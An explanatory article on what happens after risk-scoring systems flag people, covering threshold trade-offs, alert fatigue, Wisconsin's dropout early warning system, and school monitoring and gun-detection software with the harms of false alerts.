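# What happens after a model raises a flag about a person at risk

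## From a risk score to an action

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event is for a particular person, such as a pupil dropping out of school, a hospital patient suddenly deteriorating, or a defendant failing to appear in court. A statistical model calculates the score from patterns in the records of earlier people whose outcomes are known. Schools, hospitals, child welfare agencies, courts and police forces use these scores to pick out a few people from a large number. In most of these settings, when a score passes a set level, the software sends a staff member a notice, called a flag or an alert, and that person decides whether to do anything.

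Scoring people for risk is older than machine learning. Child protection agencies have used risk checklists for decades, and comparisons going back to the 1950s have mostly found that statistical formulas predict at least as well as experienced professionals. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe both this record and some systems that were accurate on paper but, once in use, failed to improve anyone's health, schooling or safety. They argue that the prediction, the decision a person makes after seeing it, and the outcome are separate, and that evaluations too often stop at the prediction.

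### The steps in between

Eight steps lead from a model to a known result. The model computes a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. The flag reaches somebody, who reads it, judges it against what else they know, and acts. The action has some effect on the flagged person, and someone records the outcome. A good prediction can be wasted at any of these steps.

A risk score may accurately predict the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used healthcare model that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The model looked fair to Black and white patients when judged on costs. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they faced more obstacles to getting care, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

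Getting a risk score to the people who make the decision can be difficult. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where small teams meet in the morning and afternoon to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect deserve a closer look. The county introduced a risk score in December 2021. Children whose reports came up at either meeting had scores, but a technical limit in the county's case software meant that only the morning teams could see the scores.

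Staff who receive a score may not read it or act on it. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Staff should sometimes overrule a score. The western county's score draws on a family's history and deliberately excludes the content of the current report, so a team that hears of a new injury has good reason to disregard a low score.

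Acting on a flag takes time, money and usually the cooperation of the flagged person. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that patients ignore reminders and students don't reply to advisers. The action also may not help. If a school can identify every future dropout but has only a leaflet to offer them, they will probably drop out anyway. The recorded outcome is also an unreliable test of the prediction, because the action changes it. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

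Losses compound across the five steps of delivery, reading, judgement, action and effect. If each step loses one in ten of the correct flags that reach it, only about 59 in 100 end in a benefit.

### How many flags, and how many of them true

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 are truly at risk, a base rate of 1%. If a system flags 80 of them and misses 20, its sensitivity (the share of at-risk people it flags) is 80%. If its specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged) is 90%, it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900 people, or 990.

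Staff therefore receive 80 + 990 = 1,070 flags, and the chance that any one of them is correct is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%. This share of flagged people who are truly at risk is called the positive predictive value. For base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, it equals sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)). It is low here mainly because only 100 people are at risk, so a 10% error rate among the other 9,900 produces far more false flags than true ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 10%, the positive predictive value would be 47%.

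Suppose staff have time to follow up only 200 flags. If they choose at random, they will reach 200 × 80/1,070, or about 15, of the 80 people the model correctly flagged. The other 65 and the 20 people the model missed will get no follow-up.

An obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The table compares four thresholds for one model, with the same population and the same 200 follow-ups available. The figures are invented but consistent with each other.

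| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | At-risk people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 15 |
| 60% | 97% | 60 | 297 | 17% | 34 |
| 40% | 99% | 40 | 99 | 29% | 40 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20 |

Each rise in the threshold misses more people and lightens the load. For a while staff reach more people at risk all the same, because they waste fewer follow-ups on false flags. Then the gain runs out. At the highest setting they can check all 40 flags with 160 follow-ups to spare, and they reach half as many people as they did one setting lower. (Staff who work down the list from the highest score, instead of choosing at random, avoid much of this. Even at the lowest threshold they would find more than 40. But many services take people first come, first served, or hold that every request deserves equal treatment.)

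Hospital data show the same trade-off. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) applied a model that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours to past hospital stays, and counted the alerts it would have produced. The model rescored every patient each hour. Counting only first alerts, a threshold of 0.01 produced 248,356 alerts, of which 14,626 were true, and a threshold of 0.04 produced 61,753, of which 8,351 were true. The higher threshold therefore removes three quarters of the alerts but also loses 43% of the true ones. Each further increase removes fewer alerts for each true one lost, from about 40 when the threshold goes from 0.01 to 0.02 to only about 16 when it goes from 0.03 to 0.04. If every hourly alert is counted, the lowest threshold produces 3.6 million alerts.

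The best threshold depends on the service as much as on the model. Chan and colleagues imagine 100 people, each with a 10% chance of asking for help unprompted and a 60% chance after a flag. Flagging the 40 highest-scoring people produces about 30 requests. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should flag 60 people. If it has ten places, the people who ask compete for them and those with little need crowd out those with more, so it should flag 30 people instead of 40.

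They then ran a simulation on data from a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in eight New York hospitals. They measured benefit as the number of patients truly in need who got care. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit achieved by the best threshold. When each model used its best threshold, a model with slightly worse overall accuracy (0.806 against 0.826, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) could also do up to 22.8% better. Because this is a simulation, the numbers estimate how much could be at stake, not what any hospital lost.

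### What staff do with flags

An override is a decision that departs from what the score or alert recommends. The usual explanation for frequent overrides is alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention as alerts pile up, especially false or repeated ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that the term covers two mechanisms. One is overload, in which staff have too much information and too little time to sort the useful alerts from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, and desensitisation for newer or differently presented ones. Once overriding has become a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*,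 clinicians miss the warnings that could have prevented harm.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it against other evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems because the system didn't flag them, two kinds of mistake that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes. In the worked example, a teacher or nurse could make the second kind by taking the lack of a flag as reassurance about the 20 people at risk who never triggered one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, contrast automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to give the system's advice too little weight. Complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for one's decisions reduces it.

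Staff may also systematically act on some flags and not others, which is selective follow-up. At a community mental health clinic in South Australia, software raised a flag when prescription records suggested that a patient had stopped taking a medicine. Two clinicians then decided what to do and typed a short reason. *Examining clinician choice to follow-up (or not) on automated notifications* (Thorpe, Strobel and Bidargaddi, 2023) analysed 331 of these flags. The clinicians followed up 71 of them, or about a fifth, including 37 of 102 flags for antipsychotics, 23 of 130 for antidepressants and 2 of 50 for anti-anxiety drugs.

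The notes give good reasons for some of these dismissals, which might otherwise look like neglect. In 79 cases the drug was probably one that patients take only when they need it, so a gap between prescriptions was no cause for concern. In 22 the prescription was probably a short-term one, and in 13 the patient lived somewhere that supervised medication. The reasoning was weaker for another 68 flags, where the only stated ground was that the patient had been seeing a general practitioner, who presumably knew about the change, though nobody checked.

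Staff can be right to ignore a flag even when they know nothing extra about the person. At a positive predictive value of 7.5%, roughly 12 flags in 13 concern someone who is not at risk. That error rate is acceptable if the flag leads to a phone call, but it may be far too high for a child abuse investigation, which is a heavy burden on a family that has done nothing wrong. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that staff are careless. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when doctors prescribe drugs. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate.

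### Acknowledged, acted on, better off

Studies of alerts report "response" or "acceptance" rates that can mean three different things. Staff may have acknowledged the flag by opening it or clicking a button. They may have done something for the person that they would not otherwise have done. Or the person may have ended up better off than they would have been without the flag. Only the third is the purpose of the system, and it is by far the hardest to measure.

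Ancker and colleagues, for example, counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it pointed to. Their measure did not show whether the patient then had the vaccination or blood test. In the western county, use of the child protection score seems to have risen over time while its effect on decisions faded, so tracking use alone would have suggested growing success. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the teams had either learned from the score or stopped heeding it. The model may also have become less accurate.

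Similarly, acting on a flag doesn't always benefit the patient. The South Australian clinicians followed up 71 flags. They confirmed that the patient was taking the medicine in 46 cases and found that the patient had stopped in only about a dozen.

Measuring the benefit of a flag requires comparing flagged people with similar people whose flags nobody saw, and a careless comparison can mislead. Two comparisons from the western county gave opposite results, and both are weak evidence of the tool's effect, because staff chose when to consult the score and the cases may have differed to begin with. In the first, teams used the score for 4,424 of 12,243 child referrals. Within two years, 56% of those children were the subject of another report, compared with 51% of the rest. In the second, which had a larger sample, the rate was about three percentage points lower when teams used the score.

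A randomised trial removes that problem by randomising who sees the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers computed a pretrial risk score for every case over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, and randomised whether the judge saw it. According to Liu and colleagues, seeing the score made a negligible difference to the judges' decisions overall, and defendants' later behaviour differed little. Because the researchers tracked decisions as well as outcomes, the trial also helps explain why outcomes differed so little. The score barely changed the judges' decisions, so it had little chance to affect anyone else. The trial can't show what would have happened if the judges had followed the score. Trials in this field also tend to be too small to detect the modest effects one should expect.

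When nobody is willing to run a randomised trial, comparing people just above and just below a cut-off is often the next best option. The two groups are much alike, so a sudden jump at the cut-off in how staff treat people, or in how they fare, is probably due to the flag. Haim and Vaithianathan tried this at the points where the score display changed colour. They found that teams were more likely to send a case for formal investigation where the display turned from orange to red, but they found no effect where it turned from yellow to orange. The method gives persuasive evidence only about people near the cut-off, which leaves out those at highest risk.

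An audit instead assesses whether staff responded sensibly. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors and nurses reviewed patients' charts and checked each override against published guidelines. Agreement between reviewers was high in the studies that reported it. Auditors have to judge a decision by what staff could have known at the time, because someone who reasonably ignores flags with a 7.5% chance of being true will look wrong in hindsight about one time in 13. A reasonable response also doesn't guarantee a good result, and only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients came to harm.

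## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools

About nine in ten pupils in Wisconsin's public schools finish high school on time, but in 2022 the figure was 94% for white pupils, 82% for Hispanic pupils and 71% for Black pupils. In 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million in the two-year budget to send directly to struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker dropped the request and cut nearly $800 million from state school funding. The department then looked for a technical solution, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a summary by The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology. In 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), and for the next decade it sent schools lists of younger pupils who might not graduate.

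### How the list worked

DEWS estimated each pupil's chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. Its models used more than 40 facts. Some described the pupil's record, such as test scores, attendance, suspensions and changes of school. Others were race, gender, disability, whether the pupil qualified for free or cheaper lunches, and averages for the whole year group. Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. Because graduation comes years later, the model that scored eighth-graders (aged about 13) in 2020-21 was trained on data from the eighth-graders of 2011-12 to 2015-16.

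The score ran from 0 to 100, with a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's help page for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, defines the labels. A pupil was high risk (red) if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk (green) if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk (yellow) otherwise. With the usual margin, red meant a score below about 75.5, so a pupil with an estimated 70% chance of graduating got a red label. Each year about 11% of pupils were red and 6% yellow.

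The department released a preliminary list at the start of the school year and a final one once it had full records for the previous year. School administrators had to log on to see the lists. The main users were high school counsellors deciding which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department advised them to start with the red names but did not require it.

Schools received little with the list beyond an action guide, some training sessions and references to research on preventing dropout, according to Clune and Knowles (2016) in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*. Schools got no money for acting on the list and faced no penalty for ignoring it. Knowles, who had built DEWS, and Clune concede that the link from the list to any actual help was weaker than it could have been, and that the policy often reached administrators but went no further. For a pupil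 flagged red with poor attendance, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction suggested a research-based attendance programme but left the school to find one.

### The effect on graduation

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts through to graduation. The labels sorted pupils by risk. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and just under 70% of those labelled red. In about 80% of random pairings of a graduate with a non-graduate, the graduate had the higher score. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order, which is what a counsellor with limited time needs.

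Most pupils with a red label graduated on time, because few pupils overall fail to do so. About 30% of red-labelled pupils missed on-time graduation, three times the state average. Overall, 7 to 10 in every 100 pupils did not graduate on time, and by these figures roughly 3 of them had a red label, or somewhere between a third and a half.

The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just either side of a cut-off, as Haim and Vaithianathan did with the child protection score. They estimated τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | u = 78.5], where u is the score plus its margin. This is the average change in the chance of graduating when a pupil at the cut-off gets a red label instead of a yellow one. They fitted a line to graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They used only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year,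 and checked that pupils on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and race.

| Comparison | Pupils | Change in graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red against yellow, within 1 point of the cut-off | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Same, within half a point | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Same, within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Same, within 1 point, non-white pupils only | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7 to 10.7 |
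| Same, within 1 point, girls only | 782 | −0.1 | −10 to 10 |
| Yellow against green, within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

The findings are too uncertain to show that DEWS had no effect on graduation for the pupils it labelled high risk, although The Markup, which saw them before publication, reported that it had none. The estimated gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The interval includes gains of twice that size, but also zero and a small harm. The estimate also depends on how wide a band of pupils is used, and halves when the band doubles. Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusions insensitive to this choice, and every interval does include zero.

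Even a precise estimate would have covered only part of what DEWS might do, because the comparison is between pupils with two different labels, not between pupils with and without the system. A counsellor who saw scores of 75.4 and 75.6 might sensibly have treated the two pupils alike. A school that gave the same help to every pupil labelled red or yellow would also show no effect in this comparison, however good the help was.

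The study also had no record of what any school did for any pupil. The closest evidence was log-in data, which show that about two thirds of districts opened the system at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. Large districts and those with low graduation rates used it more. No earlier log-in data survive, and the pupils in the study should already have started high school by 2018, so later log-ins have to serve as a proxy for what their counsellors did.

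### Whether schools needed individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed to score individual pupils at all. They trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data, while the other used only facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as school test averages, district spending and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils whom each model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time when the model used all the data, compared with 68% when it used only surroundings.

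The argument is that this difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. Suppose some form of help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, which is possible for anyone whose chance is below 95%. Both groups are far below that, so helping 1,000 pupils from either group would produce 50 extra graduates. School-level targeting would also be cheaper and easier to explain, and it would allow remedies such as smaller classes, which schools can't provide just by singling out individual pupils.

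The weak point is the assumption that help adds the same number of points to every pupil's chance of graduating. Suppose instead that help works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate. Among 1,000 pupils chosen with individual data, 390 would have failed without help, so about 49 more would graduate. Among 1,000 chosen by surroundings, 320 would have failed, so 40 more would graduate. Using individual scores would then lead to about a fifth more pupils graduating because of the help. But the pupils chosen by surroundings had better attendance and higher test scores, so they may be easier to help, which would favor choosing by surroundings. Nobody has measured which possibility is closer to the truth.

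The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all pupils who leave without a diploma, and the paper warns against applying the lesson to places like New York City. Even in Wisconsin, school-level targeting misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test group fell outside the school-level high-risk list despite having an individual estimate below 90%. A school that gets too few extra tutors for everyone also still has to choose which pupils see them.

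### What the schools did with it

Of the 80 districts, out of more than 400, that answered an informal survey by The Markup, 38% said they used DEWS. That is well below the two thirds that logged on, possibly just because some districts opened the dashboard without using it. Sara Croney, the superintendent of one district, said the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" In Racine, middle schools had used the predictions to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A low predicted chance of graduating seems a poor reason to put a child in that programme. Staff in another district, Cudahy, had never heard of DEWS and were keen to try it until the superintendent read The Markup's findings.

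When Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and it was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils. The state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair, according to The Markup, yet its action guide didn't mention that race was an input.

The Markup's finding seems to conflict with that of Perdomo and colleagues, who found that the scores underestimated white pupils' chances of graduating the most. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils scored around 35 and the rest around 60. A counsellor working up from the lowest score would therefore reach the white pupils first, although the others were just as likely to fail to graduate. The two findings are compatible if The Markup's error rate is the share of eventual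 graduates who got a red label. A group with a lower graduation rate has a larger share of pupils below the cut-off, so a larger share of its future graduates get a red label. Black and Hispanic pupils could then be wrongly labelled as likely to fail more often, while those at real risk are placed too far down the counsellor's list.

Pupils who spoke to The Markup called the labels stigmatising. Mia Townsend, a Black pupil at Cudahy High School, argued that the state should use such figures to improve schools like the ones she had attended in Milwaukee, an idea close to the school-level proposal. The labels' uncertain benefit may also be a legal problem. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that a stigmatising label with no demonstrable benefit could violate American civil rights law,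 which allows a government to treat people differently by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, declined to answer detailed questions. She said that "the data analysis isn't racist. It's math that reflects our systems", and that the department needed tools like DEWS because the education system was racist. She later told the reporters that they had fundamentally misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not explain what they had misunderstood.

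Six months after the investigation came out, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction took the scores down. In a letter to districts, it called this a pause, effective 12 October 2023, while it explored tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils. The letter did not mention race or accuracy. As of August 2026 the scores were still unavailable, and the department said their future was still under evaluation. Its early warning tools now include a dashboard on absenteeism and another that previews which pupils may fall into each school's "target group" on state report cards. On-time graduation reached a record 92% in 2024-25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That figure shows little about the effect of losing DEWS, because those pupils had passed through middle school while it was running.

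### A list with a procedure attached

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of a fuller package elsewhere in the Midwest. The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) combines a tool for flagging pupils with a seven-step routine. A school sets up a team that has authority and meets regularly, loads its data, reviews the flags, and looks into why each pupil is struggling. The team then assigns help, checks whether it is working, and revises the process for the following year. The researchers randomly assigned 37 high schools to start EWIMS in 2014/15 and 36 to carry on as usual for a year. The schools had 37,671 pupils in their first or second year.

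After one year, 10% of pupils in EWIMS schools were chronically absent, meaning they had missed at least a tenth of school time, compared with 14% in the other schools. In EWIMS schools, 21% of pupils had failed at least one course, compared with 26% in the others. Both differences were statistically significant. The share of pupils suspended was the same in both groups (9%), as was the share with too few credits to graduate on time (14%). The trial ended too early to measure graduation. Mac Iver and others came to similar conclusions in a second trial, which ran in 41 schools over two years, according to Perdomo and colleagues.

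The schools hardly followed the routine, so it is hard to credit it for the improvement. Only two carried out the full model at a moderate or high level and eight gave up during the year, according to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary from the regional research centre behind the trial. Schools struggled with importing data, staff turnover and a lack of time. EWIMS schools were more likely than the others to have a team responsible for pupils at risk, but they reviewed data no more often and did not differ in the number or type of interventions they offered. Perhaps the teams directed the same help to pupils who needed it more, but this is a guess because the trial did not track which pupils received which interventions.

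*Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) examined a free, optional state system that scores pupils' dropout risk without using race or income. Pupils with a score were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable pupils without one. This probably overstates the benefit, because schools chose whom to score and often left out pupils who arrived mid-year, and changing schools is itself a sign of risk. A comparison of whole schools, which avoids some of this bias, found no detectable difference from merely using the system. Using it several times a year was associated with a graduation rate 0.8 percentage points higher, though the researchers acknowledge that schools that do so may well be better run in other ways. In their small survey, 39% of participating schools used no data when deciding how to intervene.

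The other study, by Johnson, Rentz and colleagues (2026), covers an early warning system for reading in the nine public elementary schools of the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific. It found that by 2023/24, two to three years after adopting the system, the schools generally followed its seven steps. So schools can carry out these steps, at least in a small school system where a flag leads to a defined kind of reading support. The study used surveys and interviews about implementation and did not test whether the children read better.

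The lack of a response to the list seems to have limited DEWS more than the list's own faults did. The list had real faults, especially in how it ranked pupils of different races, but it picked out a group whose graduation rate was more than 20 points below the state's. A model with no individual data did nearly as well, which suggests that finding these pupils was never the hard part. The evidence can't show that a procedure would have fixed the problem, since the EWIMS schools improved without really following theirs. None of these studies compared schools that had only a list with schools that also had a working plan.

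Schools may also have had too little to offer the pupils who were flagged. Clausen and colleagues note that many dropout prevention programmes over the past 40 years have had disappointing results. Money was also short. The grant that Wisconsin's governor refused in 2011 would have provided about $10 million a year. Each grade had around 65,000 pupils, 11% of them rated red, so the grant would have come to roughly $350 a year for each red pupil in the four grades DEWS covered.

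## School monitoring software that flags pupils

Monitoring software is much harder to ignore than Wisconsin's dropout list, which came out twice a year and which about a third of districts never looked at. Products such as Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Lightspeed Alert scan what pupils write, search for and store on school accounts and devices, looking for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. An alert can reach staff within minutes, at any hour, with the pupil's name and the words that triggered it. Thousands of American school districts use such software, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025).

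### From a pupil's screen to a phone call

For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss read the websites of the 14 companies they found selling this monitoring to American schools. The websites are marketing and date from early 2024, but they give a fair idea of the route an alert takes.

If a pupil types "I don't want to be here any more" into a school Google document at 11pm on a Saturday, software may still scan the sentence, because 12 of the 14 companies monitor pupils around the clock, wherever they are. The software then checks whether to flag it. Ten companies say they use AI for this step but explain little about how it works. GoGuardian doesn't make clear how it generates its alerts.

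O'Daffer and colleagues found that a human review team checks alerts at six companies, including GoGuardian and Lightspeed. They found no such team at the other eight. Including Gaggle in the eight may be a mistake, because Gaggle advertises that its staff will respond to crises, which would require someone to read the alerts.

The alert then goes to someone the school has named in advance, such as a counsellor or a principal. Ten companies send alerts outside school hours, and ten keep their own staff on call to help the school respond. Gaggle and a smaller vendor, Netsweeper, say they contact the police "as needed" after hours. Six companies let parents see their child's alerts. With the others, parents depend on the school to tell them. The same sentence written by a pupil could therefore lead to a call from a school counsellor or a visit from a police officer the pupil has never met.

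Districts find it hard to turn off the alerts, even in the holidays. Talmage Clubbs, who directs counselling in a Missouri district, told the *New York Times* of the summer break that "the consequences of switching it off is that somebody can die" (quoted in Reason's *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides*, 2024). Sorting and answering alerts took about a quarter of Clubbs's working hours and a third of the other counsellors' time.

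### How many alerts matter

Vendors do not disclose their false-alert rates, so the public learns them only where a district has kept and released its own records. The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where Lurye obtained the data through a records request. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, or about four a day. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

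That leaves roughly 400 alerts that staff thought warranted concern. Officials also say the software has detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of those fell within the same ten months, they would probably make up less than a tenth of all alerts. So the positive predictive value is about a third for finding pupils worth talking to, and much lower for finding pupils in immediate danger. Both figures depend on staff's judgments at the time. Nobody has reported what later happened to the pupils whose alerts staff dismissed, or how many pupils in danger the software missed.

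Figures from other districts are hard to compare with these. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment, in the year to October 2024, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press story republished by Value The Markets. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. Vancouver's rate is about eighty times higher, and differences between the pupils surely can't explain the whole gap. The Polk figure covers alerts that reached the district's school safety programme, and probably leaves out milder ones that went to someone else.

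Lawrence later changed its settings to reduce false alerts, but there are no figures to show whether this worked. Dunn reports in *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* that the district delayed for months and wanted $13,000 when pupils who were suing it asked for more records. The pupils' side says the monitoring has continued under another name.

### What happened to flagged pupils

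Some counsellors value even false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said an alert gave her the chance to meet a pupil she might not have met before and "build that relationship". That is a benefit, although a school could introduce counsellors to pupils without reading the pupils' email. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed argues more broadly that the software helps understaffed schools notice early signs of bullying, self-harm or abuse and be "proactive rather than punitive".

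In Lawrence, the principal's office summoned pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their work as containing nudity. The software had already deleted the photographs from their school accounts, so only pupils with copies elsewhere could show that the flag was wrong. Another pupil triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* reports that pupils also allege the software blocked an emailed request for records, and that Gaggle denies compromising privacy. Student journalists and artists sued the district in August 2025, arguing that the surveillance was unconstitutional.

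The consequences are far worse when an alert leads to the police. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that they could not speak to their daughter until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

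Her mother blames "stupid technology" that picks up words without context. But software that looks for threats would be expected to flag that sentence, and the adults who received it could have read the rest of the chat. A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which may have discouraged those adults from using their judgement. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Gaggle advertises that it will contact the police itself when it sees a need.

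In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of the hospitalisations may have saved a child's life. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging. No one can say whether the alerts did more good than harm without knowing how many of the 72 hospitalisations involved a child in real danger.

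Even a correct alert can expose a pupil. According to The Independent, reporters who asked Vancouver for records received almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents by mistake. Anyone with the link could read the documents without a password.

### Whether monitoring prevents self-harm

No published study appears to measure whether monitoring software reduces suicide or self-harm. O'Daffer and colleagues describe a "dearth" of research on whether these products improve outcomes for pupils.

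The best-known study is *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), which RAND, an American research institute, calls a preliminary examination. It drew on interviews with school staff, parents and advocates. RAND concluded that monitoring could be one useful way to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site, but the people it interviewed worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. RAND advised districts to consult their communities and to tell pupils and parents about the monitoring. Such interviews can establish that a counsellor believes an alert saved a pupil, but not what would have happened without the alert, since a friend or teacher might have spoken up. Jessica Welburn Paige, one of the researchers, said of such tools in RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024) that there was "limited systematic evidence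 that they work".

*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021) has more data. It used alerts from Bark, a company whose free tools then covered more than five million children, to link warning signs online with later suicidal behaviour. This helps to show whether such signs predict that behaviour, but the study doesn't compare monitored pupils with unmonitored ones, so it can't show whether an alert helps.

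Districts about to adopt the software could test it fairly by switching it on in randomly chosen schools first and comparing hospital visits for self-harm. One district would have too few cases to learn much, but a vendor with millions of pupils could organise a trial across many. Clubbs's fear of switching the software off suggests why districts might refuse, and vendors that already sell the product widely have little reason to press them.

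### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Schools also use software that looks for guns in camera footage. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a system from Omnilert in 2023. When the software detects an object that resembles a firearm, Omnilert's staff review the image and may forward it to the district's safety staff, who either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Principals get the same messages, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

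On 20 October 2025, a pupil named Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged the object in his hand, the company's reviewers passed the image on, and the district received the alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a facilitator from the county police department had reviewed and cancelled the alert.

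At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", and drew their guns. Allen and three friends say in a lawsuit that officers made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

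Smith had received the cancellation but hadn't seen it, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education that The Baltimore Banner reported. She had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. Smith tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

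Fifteen people received the original alert, ten of them in the police department. The department's facilitator helped to cancel it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but neither the district's statement nor the reported findings mention anyone telling the resource officer, the precinct or the officers on their way that it had been a mistake.

Three human reviewers quickly rejected the picture, but the cancellation came as a separate text and left the original picture unchanged. According to the lawsuit, Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot, which would not have shown the cancellation. The report that brought the police described a person with a weapon, although the only evidence was the picture the reviewers had already rejected.

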